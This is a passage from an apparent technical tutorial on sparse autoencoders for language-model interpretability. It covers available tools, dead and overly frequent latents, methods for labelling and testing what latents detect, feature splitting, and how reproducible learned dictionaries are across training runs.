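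SAELens, now in version 6, can load a trained autoencoder with one command that names the collection and the layer. It works with any model written in PyTorch, the most common machine-learning framework, as long as the activations have the right number of dimensions. Autoencoders trained with the library come with a file of their settings, and these settings are often a better starting point for a new run than the library's defaults.

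Someone who would rather not write code can start on Neuronpedia. In autumn 2026 its search covered more than 50 million latents and other directions. Visitors can search by description, or enter a sentence and see which latents respond most strongly. They can also turn a latent up and watch the model's output change. The site has several collections of latents for GPT-2 small, including one by Joseph Bloom for the residual stream at every layer and one by OpenAI.

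Gemma Scope 2 is the largest of the recent collections aimed at researchers outside the big companies. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page lists autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, along with transcoders, which are similar networks that predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The collection's Hugging Face pages link to notebooks for using it and for training a JumpReLU autoencoder.

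Beginners who want a guided route can use the free online exercises from ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers. *New ARENA material* (2026) describes a reorganised course, in which one set of exercises covers single autoencoders and another covers circuits, the connections between latents. Each set takes a day or two. Linear probes now have their own set, which comes before the autoencoders. ARENA used to advise students against coding assistants, but now leans towards having them use language models to go faster and work by hand only on the parts that seem worth it.

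### Abnormally large activations

A beginner's first autoencoder on GPT-2 small may reach an explained variance above 99%, but this figure mostly reflects a few very large activations, usually at the first token of each passage. Gao and colleagues found that in all but the first and last layers, the first token's activation vector is more than ten times as long as the others.

The likely reason is how attention works. Each attention head has to spread a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can read, even when none is relevant. Models learn to put the unneeded weight on a token where it does little harm, often the first, and the huge activation there helps the heads pick out that token.

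A made-up example shows how a single direction can inflate explained variance. Suppose ordinary activations have a total variance of 1, and one token in 64 also has a component of length 30, always in the same direction. This component adds a variance of 900 × 1/64 × 63/64, or about 13.8, so one direction accounts for 93% of the total. An autoencoder that reproduces this direction perfectly but captures only 80% of the remaining variance has an explained variance of 1 − 0.2/14.8, or 98.6%.

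Delisle and Tan measured this in their ten models. In the middle layers, the direction of greatest variance, called the first principal component, accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. In GPT-2 small, it accounted for 97%, and the autoencoders explained 99.6% of the total variance but only about 86% of the variance outside that direction. The gap was widest in Qwen-2.5-7B, where an autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside that direction.

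The large direction also distorts the search for important latents. A common way to rank latents is to set each one to zero and measure how much worse the language model's predictions become. Delisle and Tan used this method, then looked for the top 50 latents in a second autoencoder that differed only in its random starting point. They counted two latents as the same if the cosine of the angle between their decoder directions was at least 0.7. In GPT-2 small, 47 of the 50 had no counterpart, whereas about 27 of 50 latents picked at random would have had none.

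A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the large component is (6, 0). One latent with decoder direction (1, 0) can reproduce it with a value of 6. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also reproduce it, with a value of 5 each, because their vertical parts cancel. Under TopK, these solutions are equally good as long as both fit within k, and more latents allow endless variations. Each training run ends up with a different one. Setting the first of the two latents to zero leaves (3, −4), which has a large vertical part that was not in the activation. This makes the language model's predictions worse, so the latent ranks as important.

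This seems to happen in real models. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of a top latent's contribution that lay outside the large direction, they still caused 88% to 100% of the damage in the four models they tested. On tokens with huge activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents were used to rebuild that direction.

An L1 penalty discourages such arrangements because the two slanted latents' values add up to 10, while the single latent needs only 6. Adding a penalty to TopK on GPT-2 small raised the share of top latents with a counterpart from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction error. ReLU autoencoders, which already have the penalty, reached at least 95% in all eight models compared. TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU all had the problem in the badly affected models. Comparisons of reconstruction error don't show this advantage of the older ReLU rule.

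There are several ways around the problem:

- **Leaving out the first token** is the simplest. In Llama-3.1-8B it cut the large direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%, so it is worth measuring again afterwards.
- **Rescaling each activation separately** also works well. For OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders, the unexplained share outside the large direction is 10.9 times the reported one if measured on the original activations, but only 1.03 times after rescaling. Multiplying everything by one constant doesn't help, because the first token stays just as long relative to the others.
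- **Removing the large direction before training** and adding it back to the reconstruction is Delisle and Tan's own proposal. It brought the share of top latents with a counterpart to at least 73% in every model. It reduced the error outside the large direction by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models.
- **Filtering the ranking** is the option for a downloaded autoencoder. It means ignoring latents whose squared cosine with the large direction is 0.01 or more, which excluded at most 4% of the live ones.

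The filtered ranking was somewhat more useful for changing a model's behaviour. Delisle and Tan chose five latents from each top 50 and used them to switch the model between "is" and "are". Latents from the original ranking never worked on GPT-2 small or Pythia-1.4B, while those from the filtered ranking worked 9% of the time on GPT-2 small and 32% on Pythia-1.4B. Filtering changed the results of classifiers built on latents by less than one percentage point on average.

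Their autoencoders were narrow and trained on only 5 million different activations, each drawn about 16 times, so the exact figures may not apply to better autoencoders. But they found a milder version of the effect in Gemma Scope 2, where the unexplained share outside the large direction is typically about twice the reported share. The original Gemma Scope is barely affected, and in Gemma-2-2B the top latents were more reproducible than average from the start.

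### Why latents die

A latent stops learning when it stops firing. Suppose latent i has encoder row w, constant b, decoder direction d and value z. On a token where it fires under a ReLU, the squared error gives these gradients:

gradient for d = 2z(x̂ − x)

gradient for w = 2[(x̂ − x) · d]x

When the reading on a token is negative, z is zero, so the first gradient is zero. The second is also zero, because a small change in w leaves the ReLU's output at zero. If the reading is negative on every token, training no longer changes the latent.

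A latent can die in a single step. Say w·x never exceeds 1.5 on any token in the dataset and b is −0.2, so the latent fires on tokens where w·x is above 0.2. If one oversized update moves b to −1.6, w·x + b becomes negative on every token. The language model's weights stay fixed, so training won't produce new activations that could make the latent fire again. With TopK, a latent also gets no gradient on a token where w·x + b is positive if k other latents have higher values.

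Bricken and colleagues found more dead latents with high learning rates, small batches, long training, many tokens from each passage and repeated data. An L1 penalty adds to the risk early in training, because the decoder directions are still nearly random, so firing increases the penalty but does little to improve the reconstruction. The SAELens developers therefore suggest raising the penalty gradually, over the first 5% of steps in their sample run.

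The number of latents counted as dead depends on how long the researcher waits for them to fire. Gao and colleagues called a latent dead after 10 million tokens without firing. Bricken and colleagues waited for 12,500 training steps, or about 102 million activations. A latent that fires on average once in 20 million tokens has a 61% chance of staying silent for 10 million, and so being wrongly counted as dead. This mistake is easier to make in a quick check. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, a latent that fires on average once in 100,000 has a 37% chance of looking dead.

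Some latents do fire, but so rarely that they are of little use. In one of Bricken and colleagues' autoencoders, the main group of latents fired about once per 100,000 tokens, and a separate group fired about once per 10 million. Almost none of the latents in such rare groups were interpretable, while almost all those in the main groups were. Neel Nanda found a similar group in a replication published with their paper. His autoencoder had no dead latents, but more than half fired on fewer than 1 token in 10,000, and nearly all of these detected the same direction. On one input, 95% of these rare latents fired together.

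Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues lost up to 90% of their latents. They also cite an Anthropic autoencoder in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. The problem is worst in wide autoencoders, so a run with 24,576 latents should lose a smaller share. If 90% did die, the remaining 2,458 would amount to about three per dimension instead of 32, and the run would still take just as much compute.

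### Bringing latents back

**Resampling** resets dead latents during training. Bricken and colleagues did it four times, at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a million-step run. Each time, they computed the loss on 819,200 activations and drew one activation for each dead latent, with probability proportional to the square of the activation's loss. They scaled the drawn activation to length 1 and used it as the latent's new decoder direction.

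The new encoder row pointed the same way but was a fifth as long as the live latents' rows on average, and the constant was zero. This made the latent fire weakly at first, and only on similar activations, so it didn't disturb the others much. They also reset Adam's running averages for the changed weights. Resampling increased the number of latents in the main group and lowered the loss, but it also made the loss jump suddenly, and doing it too often made training break down.

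**The auxiliary loss** works continuously. After the live latents have produced a reconstruction, Gao and colleagues take what is left over, e = x − x̂, and have dead latents reconstruct it. They use the dead latents with the highest readings, 512 of them for GPT-2 small, to produce an estimate ê. The total loss becomes

‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32)‖e − ê‖²

The second term gives dead latents a gradient even though the main reconstruction doesn't use them, and moves them towards what the live ones miss. Once a dead latent activates strongly enough to enter the top k, it counts as alive again. The term adds about 10% to the compute.

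**Initialisation** prevents many latents from dying. The usual method is to draw random decoder directions and set each encoder row to point the same way. A new latent then fires on activations that already contain some of its direction, so its contribution tends to reduce the error. If the encoder and decoder directions were drawn separately, they would be almost perpendicular in 768 dimensions. The latent would then add a direction mostly unrelated to the one it detected, which usually makes the error worse, so training would push it towards not firing. Even when the two start out aligned, training can move them apart.

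Gao and colleagues credit most of their improvement to combining the auxiliary loss with this initialisation. In their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, only 7% of latents were dead, and in most other runs almost none were. Resampling may work as well, since the ReLU autoencoders they trained for comparison on GPT-2 small, with four rounds of resampling, had as few dead latents as the TopK ones or fewer. For a small run today, aligned initialisation and an auxiliary loss should be enough, and many dead latents suggest that the learning rate is too high or the shuffling is poor.

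### Latents that fire too often

Some latents have the opposite fault and fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. They are few, but they fill much of the list of active latents that a reader sees for each token. If the L0 is 40 and 20 latents fire on every token, those 20 are half of the list for an average token. Latents that fire this often are often hard to interpret.

A penalty on L0 does nothing to prevent this, because L0 is only the sum of all the latents' firing rates. With 24,576 latents, an L0 of 40 can mean that each fires on 0.16% of tokens, or that 20 fire on every token and the other 20 come from the rest. The penalty is the same in both cases, so if frequent latents reduce the reconstruction error, training will produce them. TopK also limits only the total number of latents that fire, not how often each one does.

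Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of the firing rate. With p for a latent's firing rate and p₀ for a rate the researcher chooses, each latent's penalty is proportional to

p(1 + p/p₀)

With p₀ at 10%, the penalty on a latent that fires on half of all tokens is six times the ordinary L0 penalty, while the penalty on one that fires on 0.1% of tokens is only 1% higher than the ordinary one. The test used JumpReLU autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, trained on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The frequent latents largely disappeared, and the rest of the frequency histogram kept its shape. Reconstruction was slightly worse at the same L0 but still compared well with TopK and gated autoencoders.

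A plain average over latents showed no clear pattern in how easy they were to interpret. When Smith and colleagues weighted each latent by how often it fires, which is closer to what someone reading a random text would encounter, latents trained with the new penalty tended to be easier to interpret than those trained with the old one.

Smith and colleagues weren't sure this was an improvement. Training could lower the penalty by splitting a frequent latent into several rarer ones that are just as obscure, which would improve the histogram without making the model any easier to understand. With p₀ at 10%, a latent that fires on 40% of tokens has a penalty of 2.0, while four latents that each fire on a quarter of those tokens have a combined penalty of 0.8.

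Some frequent latents may also reflect something real in the model. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that most of them come in pairs that point in opposite directions and never fire together. Individual latents change from one training run to the next, but together they span nearly the same space each time. One would expect this if the model stores a quantity that is present on almost every token and can be positive or negative. A latent's value can't go below zero, so representing both signs takes two latents.

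Gao and colleagues also saw opposite pairs in GPT-2 small, but suspected that training had failed, leaving the second latent to cancel false activations of the first. They could still make sense of several of the most frequent latents. One fired on about 40% of tokens, more and more strongly towards the end of a passage, and another did the reverse. A third responded to the first token, always with nearly the same large value, and its many weak activations elsewhere looked like interference. The ten or so most frequent latents on GPT-2 small are therefore worth looking up before adding a penalty to remove them.

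## Working out what a latent responds to

Training does not label the latents. To find out what a latent detects, a researcher guesses from texts that activate it, tests the guess on other texts, and checks how the latent affects the model's predictions.

Latent 7470 in Joseph Bloom's autoencoder for layer 7 of GPT-2 small is good to practise on because Neuronpedia shows two automatic labels for it that disagree. GPT-3.5's label is mentions of the film "Dawn of Justice", while GPT-4o mini's is the word "Dawn" in various contexts. Neuronpedia's page for the latent draws on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens in total, and the latent fires on 0.043% of those tokens, or roughly 1,350.

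### Reading the examples

Most people start with the texts on which the latent fires most strongly. These help in guessing what it responds to but are poor evidence that the guess is right. The top 20 would be only 1.5% of this latent's firings. If all 20 came from articles about the 2016 film *Batman v Superman: Dawn of Justice*, both labels would fit, since every text would contain "Dawn".

Weaker activations can help decide between the two labels. The usual method is to divide the latent's range of activation values into bands and read a few random examples from each. If the lower bands contain other uses of "Dawn", the film label is too narrow. If they contain unrelated text, the latent is less specific than its top examples suggest.

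Bricken and colleagues measured how much the bands can differ, using a latent for Arabic script in their one-layer model. Arabic script is easy for a computer to recognise from its character codes. It made up 0.13% of the tokens in the dataset but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. The latter share was 98% where the latent's value was above 5 and 25% where the latent was barely active. Even 25% is almost 200 times the script's share of the dataset, and the weak firings add little to the reconstruction.

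Only the highlighted token and the text before it can explain a firing, because GPT-2 small has no access to later tokens. The cause may also be in text that comes before the excerpt. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) trimmed each example to the token where the latent fired and the ten tokens on either side. In Gemma Scope's autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, between 51% and 79% of the latents, depending on the autoencoder's width, then no longer fired reliably on their own examples.

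Random passages on which the latent does not activate are a weak test of a label. Latent 7470 activates so rarely that 20 such passages will probably not contain "Dawn", so they will fit either label. Near misses are a better test, and a researcher can type them into the latent's page on Neuronpedia. For this latent, they could include a mention of the comedian Dawn French, "at dawn" in lower case, and "sunrise".

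Tests like these can change the first interpretation of a latent. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) describes latent 18206 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which stood out because it promotes girls' names. It often fires on female names, especially strongly on the second piece of a name that GPT-2's vocabulary splits in two. It fires on "ole" in "Carole" but not on "ole" alone, so it seems to respond to the completed name.

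### Precision and sensitivity

Precision is the share of a latent's firings that are on the concept, and sensitivity is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires. Suppose a text contains "Dawn" 1,000 times and a latent fires 800 times, 720 of them on "Dawn". The latent's precision is 90% and its sensitivity is 72%. Examples on which the latent fires can be used to measure only precision. To measure sensitivity, the researcher has to collect cases of the concept regardless of whether the latent fires on them.

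High precision is hard to achieve for rare concepts. If a latent fired on every token in Arabic script and on just 0.13% of all other tokens, its precision would be about 50%, because other tokens far outnumber Arabic ones.

In a random sample, Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent also missed five cases of the prefix "al-" ("the"), and another latent for Arabic script fired in exactly those places. When a character takes up two tokens, the main latent typically fires only on the second. Several latents can therefore cover a concept together, and someone who watches only one of them will miss cases.

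Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity on a larger scale, without using labels, so that a bad label couldn't make a good latent look insensitive. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 texts on which it fires and asked for ten similar new ones. Sensitivity was the share of new texts on which the latent fired. In a Gemma-2-2B autoencoder with about a million latents, 1,347 of the latents they tested had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

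Most of the failures seem to come from the latents rather than from GPT-4.1 mini writing unsuitable texts. Raters compared texts with a latent's original examples without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real examples. Only about 6% of well-labelled latents had low sensitivity, but the true share may be higher because the test left out rare latents and those that need a long context.

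Wider autoencoders had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million latents compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000. Small changes in wording can also stop a latent from firing. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines latents that fire on a noun alone but not when an adjective modifies it, and finds a weak tendency for their labels to score worse.

Sensitivity depends on how broadly the label describes the concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested latent 122774 of a Gemma 2 9B autoencoder as a classifier for sentences containing "living room". The latent's automatic label was "mentions of living rooms". Its AUC was 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on text translated into French. The researchers then translated the phrase itself into 15 languages. The latent responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French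 one.

This latent detects the English phrase almost perfectly, but it has poor sensitivity to mentions of living rooms in general. The label was too broad, and more English examples would not have revealed that.

### Effects on the output

The decoder direction shows which tokens a latent directly makes more likely to come next. GPT-2 small scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the model's final vector with that token's vector. Taking the same dot products with the decoder direction shows how the latent directly raises or lowers each score, apart from a rescaling. Researchers call this method the logit lens. A logit is a token's score before the model converts it into a probability.

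The ten tokens that latent 7470 promotes most include "guard", "walker", "bringer" and "star". These have no space in front, so they continue the current word, as in Dawnguard and Dawnstar, two names from the video game *Skyrim*. The film's title would continue with "of", which isn't among the ten. This favours the "Dawn" label, though the model could predict "of" by other means. The tokens the latent suppresses most, such as "ttle" and "amins", have no visible theme, as is often the case.

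Other lists are harder to read:

- **Latent 11758**, from the same autoencoder, promotes "arena", "arenas" and "adium". GPT-4o mini labelled it as mentions of the word "Arena", according to Neuronpedia. GPT-2 small uses the same table to read tokens in and to score them at the end, so a direction that merely records the current word also scores high for that word. The list may therefore show what the latent reads more than what it predicts.
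- **Latent 18651** has one label about emphasis and another about negation. The tokens it promotes, which Neuronpedia shows as symbols such as "£", "½" and "°", don't help to decide between them.
- **Latent 89** in layer 8 seemed to promote tokens made of two capital letters, judging by the top of its list. When Bloom and Lin plotted the scores of the whole vocabulary, they found that it promotes tokens in capitals generally.

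The logit lens also skips the layers between the autoencoder and the output. Five layers follow the point where the layer 7 autoencoder reads the stream, and a latent's direction can affect them in ways the dot products don't show. *Query Lens* (2026) accounts for some of these indirect effects and finds coherent tokens for latents that the logit lens doesn't explain.

Ablation, or setting a latent to zero, can also test whether the model uses the latent on a particular text. The researcher subtracts only the latent's contribution from the original activation, which keeps the autoencoder's reconstruction errors out of the comparison. For latent 7470, the obvious check is whether ablation changes the probability of "guard" after "Dawn".

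When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent in this way, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script. In one short passage, the only prediction that improved was for a full stop. Removing the latent had a larger effect where it had been more active, as one would expect if the model uses it.

If ablation changes nothing, other latents may carry the same information, or the token may be too unlikely for the latent's effect to matter. A latent that adds 2 to one token's score and nothing to the others multiplies that token's odds by e², or about 7.4. This raises a probability of 20% to 65%, but a probability of 0.1% to only 0.7%.

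Amplification does the reverse, setting the latent to a high value and letting the model write. When Bricken and colleagues gave their model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the Arabic latent at its highest observed value, the model continued in Arabic script. Amplification shows what a direction can make the model do, but it is weaker evidence about normal behaviour, especially when the value is higher than any in real text. Setting the value too high can also ruin the output. Stanford NLP's *Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) from Gemma Scope* demonstrates amplification in code on Gemma-2-2B.

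Labels based on activating texts often miss these effects. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) amplified a latent while the model continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two random latents. GPT-4o mini then chose which of the three sets of texts matched the first latent's label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

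For residual-stream latents in Gemma-2-2B, the choice was correct 49% of the time with labels based on activating texts and 56.5% with labels based on promoted tokens. Labels based on activating texts were better for predicting which inputs make the latent fire. Combining both kinds of evidence gave the best results overall.

In one example, a latent fires on sentences about business and competition and promotes the idea of war. Together, its inputs and outputs suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

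Promoted tokens can also help find texts that activate a latent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took Gemma-2-2B latents that Neuronpedia listed as dead and wrote prompts from the tokens they promote or suppress. Of the residual-stream latents, 62% fired on at least one prompt. Most of the successful prompts were just a start marker and a single token, so they show that the latent can fire but not that it has a role in ordinary text.

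### Automated interpretation

Checking 24,576 latents by hand is impractical, so researchers have language models write the labels. Smith and colleagues' prompt includes the examples that activate a latent most strongly, examples from each part of its activation range, and random text that doesn't activate it. The pipeline in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cuts each example to a short snippet, brackets every token on which the latent exceeds 10% of its maximum activation, and prompts the model for a description of at most 20 words.

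Researchers still score labels much as Cunningham and colleagues did, by having a language model use the label to predict how strongly the latent fires on new texts. The model now usually chooses from a few levels, and the score is the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the predicted and actual levels. The score is 1 if the order is right and about 0 if the predictions are no better than chance. In a simpler version, the model predicts only whether the latent fires.

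Testing a label only on a latent's top examples can make the label look more accurate than it is. Suppose a latent fires on every "Dawn", most strongly in the title of the film *Dawn of Justice*, and the film accounts for 30% of its firings. If the test uses the ten top examples and ten random texts where the latent doesn't fire, the label "the film *Dawn of Justice*" is right on all 20. If the ten firing texts are instead drawn from the whole range of activations, about three mention the film, and the label is right on about 13. The label "the word 'Dawn'" is right on all 20 in both tests.

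Labels that are too broad can also score well when the silent texts are chosen at random. "Names of films and games" would do well in the same test, because random text rarely contains such names. Delisle and Tan therefore added texts on which the latent is silent but another latent with a similar decoder direction fires. They also took the labelling and testing texts from separate articles, and had two language models test each other's labels.

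A low score can come from a problem with the latent, the label or the scoring model. Most of the latents with high sensitivity but low scores that Tian and colleagues examined seemed easy to interpret. A high score means the label predicts when the latent fires on text like the test text. It doesn't show that the model uses the latent, and even latents from a model with random weights can score well.

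Labels can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found that latent 50817 in the same Gemma 2 9B autoencoder separated Italian entries from others with an AUC of 0.989, but GPT-4o had labelled it "names of researchers and scientific authors". The examples in the prompt may have contained Italian surnames in lists of authors, in which case the label would have fitted the examples without capturing what they had in common. A search of the labels for "Italy" would not have found this latent.

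A high AUC doesn't establish what a latent means either. Latent 50817's score shows that it separates Italian entries from the others in that dataset, but it might do so by responding to Italian spelling. In another task, the best single latent for recognising headlines from the Obama years had an AUC of 0.782, but its label described strings of numbers. The researchers considered this a spurious match.

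### Averaging scores over a whole autoencoder

Researchers often summarise an autoencoder by the average score of its latents. A plain average gives every latent the same weight, however often it fires. Suppose 99 of an autoencoder's 100 latents are clear and each fires on 0.1% of tokens, while the other is unclear and fires on 50%. By the plain average, 99% of the latents are clear.

Someone reading the active latents on ordinary text would get a very different impression. The 99 clear latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens, so together they contribute 9.9 firings per 100 tokens, while the unclear one contributes 50. Only 9.9 of the 59.9 firings, or about 17%, come from clear latents. Frequency-weighted scoring calculates this 17% figure by multiplying each latent's score by its firing rate, adding up the results, and dividing by the sum of the firing rates.

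Smith and colleagues imagine an autoencoder in which a few latents do all the reconstruction and the rest detect particular pairs of words, to show how badly a plain average over latents can mislead. In a version for GPT-2 small with 24,576 latents, 1,536 could copy the activation, as they could without a sparsity penalty, while the other 23,040 detected word pairs. By the plain average, 94% of the latents would be clear. But about 768 of the copying latents would fire on every token, along with at most one word-pair latent, so clear latents would account for at most 0.13% of the firings.

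Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both averages. The weighted one depends heavily on a few frequent latents and barely reflects rare ones, which matter more to someone looking for unusual behaviour.

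## Feature splitting and dictionaries that differ between runs

In a wider dictionary, several narrow latents often replace one broad latent, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues saw this with base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their autoencoder with 512 latents had one for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of base64 strings. The one with 4,096 latents had three for base64, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

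Of the three latents, one fires mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The third latent's pattern wasn't obvious until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces.

The split between letters and digits reflects a distinction the model uses. The tokenizer joins adjacent digits, so "8" and "9" become the single token "89". The token after a single-digit token therefore can't be another digit. The digit latent promotes mostly the same tokens as the letter latent, but gives digits much lower scores.

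Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the model has many similar features packed closely together, and that a narrow dictionary summarises them. In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (2024), Demian Till argued that splitting may instead come from the sparsity penalty, which can make latents learn common combinations of features. If Till is right, a wider dictionary may be further from the model's own features, rather than closer to them as Bricken and colleagues' view implies.

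### When the loss favours a split

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate Till's position with coloured shapes. Their example has three colours and three shapes, and every combination is equally likely. An autoencoder can reconstruct all the coloured shapes with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, or with nine, one for each combination.

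If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and have length 1, a blue square is the sum of the blue direction and the square direction. The six-latent dictionary reconstructs it with two latents, each with a value of 1, so the L1 norm is 2. The nine-latent dictionary uses only its "blue square" latent, with a value of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the nine-latent dictionary has a lower L1 penalty and half the L0, even though blue squares are not special in the data. Under TopK, using one latent instead of two also lets another latent be active. *C²R* (2026) proves, for a case with two latents, that both the L1 penalty and TopK strictly favour such solutions when the reconstructions are equally good.

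Features that vary continuously can also split. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU autoencoders on points from a circle, which has no natural dividing lines. Four latents at right angles can reconstruct every point. But a point halfway between two of them needs a value of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total, while a latent pointing straight at it would need only 1. If the two nearest latents reconstruct each point exactly, the average total is 1.27 with four latents, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24. In the experiment, the loss kept falling slightly as latents were added, until the circle had dozens of them.

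These extra latents may take the place of latents for rarer features. If the circle is present on 10% of tokens and one more latent lowers the loss there by 0.01, it lowers the average loss per token by 0.001. A latent for a feature of strength 1 present on one token in 10,000 lowers the average by at most 0.0001. In one of Michaud and colleagues' simulations, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because a single common feature took most of the latents. They don't know whether this happens in real models. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped helping.

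Changing the autoencoder's design doesn't necessarily prevent feature splitting. One alternative groups latents into blocks, so that a block can represent a feature with several dimensions. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tested this on artificial data with independent features. Some features still split arbitrarily among blocks, even when there were as many blocks as features.

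A split with no visible meaning also appeared in GPT-2 small. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) trained autoencoders on sentences in which the model has to choose between two names. The names can appear in only two orders, but the autoencoders often used ten or more latents to represent the order. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences that had nothing else obvious in common.

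A researcher needs evidence from outside the autoencoder's training to tell a useful refinement from an artefact. The narrower latents should follow a rule that holds on new text, and they should affect the model's predictions differently. The base64 digit latent passes both tests, but the name-order latents fail the first. A "blue square" latent has a clear rule, but if its direction is just the sum of "blue" and "square", it adds nothing to the two separate latents.

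Finding the same split in a second run is only limited evidence that the split is meaningful. Makelov and colleagues found that their name-order latents were more similar across random seeds and training sets than chance would explain, but had no clear meaning.

### Stitching and taking apart latents

Leask and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find what they call canonical units, a set that is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be broken down further). They trained eight autoencoders, with widths from 768 to 98,304, on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and also used two Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B.

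The stitching method adds a latent from a wider autoencoder to a narrower one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information the narrower dictionary lacked and is called a novel latent. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information already in the reconstruction. It is then called a reconstruction latent, and it replaces its counterparts in the narrower dictionary instead of being added alongside them.

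Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted latents by the cosine between decoder directions. For GPT-2 small, a latent counted as novel if its cosine with every latent in the narrower dictionary was below 0.7. For Gemma-2-2B the best cut-off was 0.4, so 0.7 doesn't suit every model.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the narrowest. One of these fires on "make sure", and its cosine similarity to its nearest neighbours in the narrower dictionary was only about 0.3. Adding all 657 to the narrower dictionary cut the squared error by almost 10%, so that dictionary was incomplete. The other 879 latents largely represented information that the 768 already captured. Some resembled several of the 768 at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble separate latents for "blue" and "square".

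Leask and colleagues tested whether such latents are combinations by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into parts for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

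Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder with 3,072 latents. Many latents in wide dictionaries are therefore at least partly combinations of latents that a narrower dictionary would find.

But the meta-autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the Einstein latent may contain something that its parts don't. The parts may not be atomic either, because the meta-autoencoder was also trained to be sparse and could also have combined several features into one latent.

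### Different seeds, different latents

Even two autoencoders of the same width can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

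Latents have no fixed order, so latent 5 in one run has no special connection to latent 5 in the other. Paulo and Belrose paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine. For example, let latents A and B from one run have these cosines with latents C and D from the other:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.10 |

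A and B are both closest to C, but only one of them can be matched with it. Pairing A with C and B with D gives a total of 1.00, while pairing A with D and B with C gives 1.65, so the algorithm chooses the second pairing.

The matching was done twice, once on decoder directions and once on encoder rows. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Across nine runs with different seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

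Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 out of 1, although its cosine similarity with its partner in the other run was only 0.10. Unmatched latents scored lower on average, but a single run evidently misses some latents that a person would find meaningful.

Leask and colleagues had found much better agreement on GPT-2 small, where 94% of latents had a counterpart in another dictionary of the same width. Their autoencoders used an L1 penalty, which probably explains much of the gap. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compares several types of autoencoder on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. It calls a latent stable if at least 95% of other runs have a latent whose decoder cosine with it is 0.7 or more, and unstable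 if at most 5% do.

| Type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

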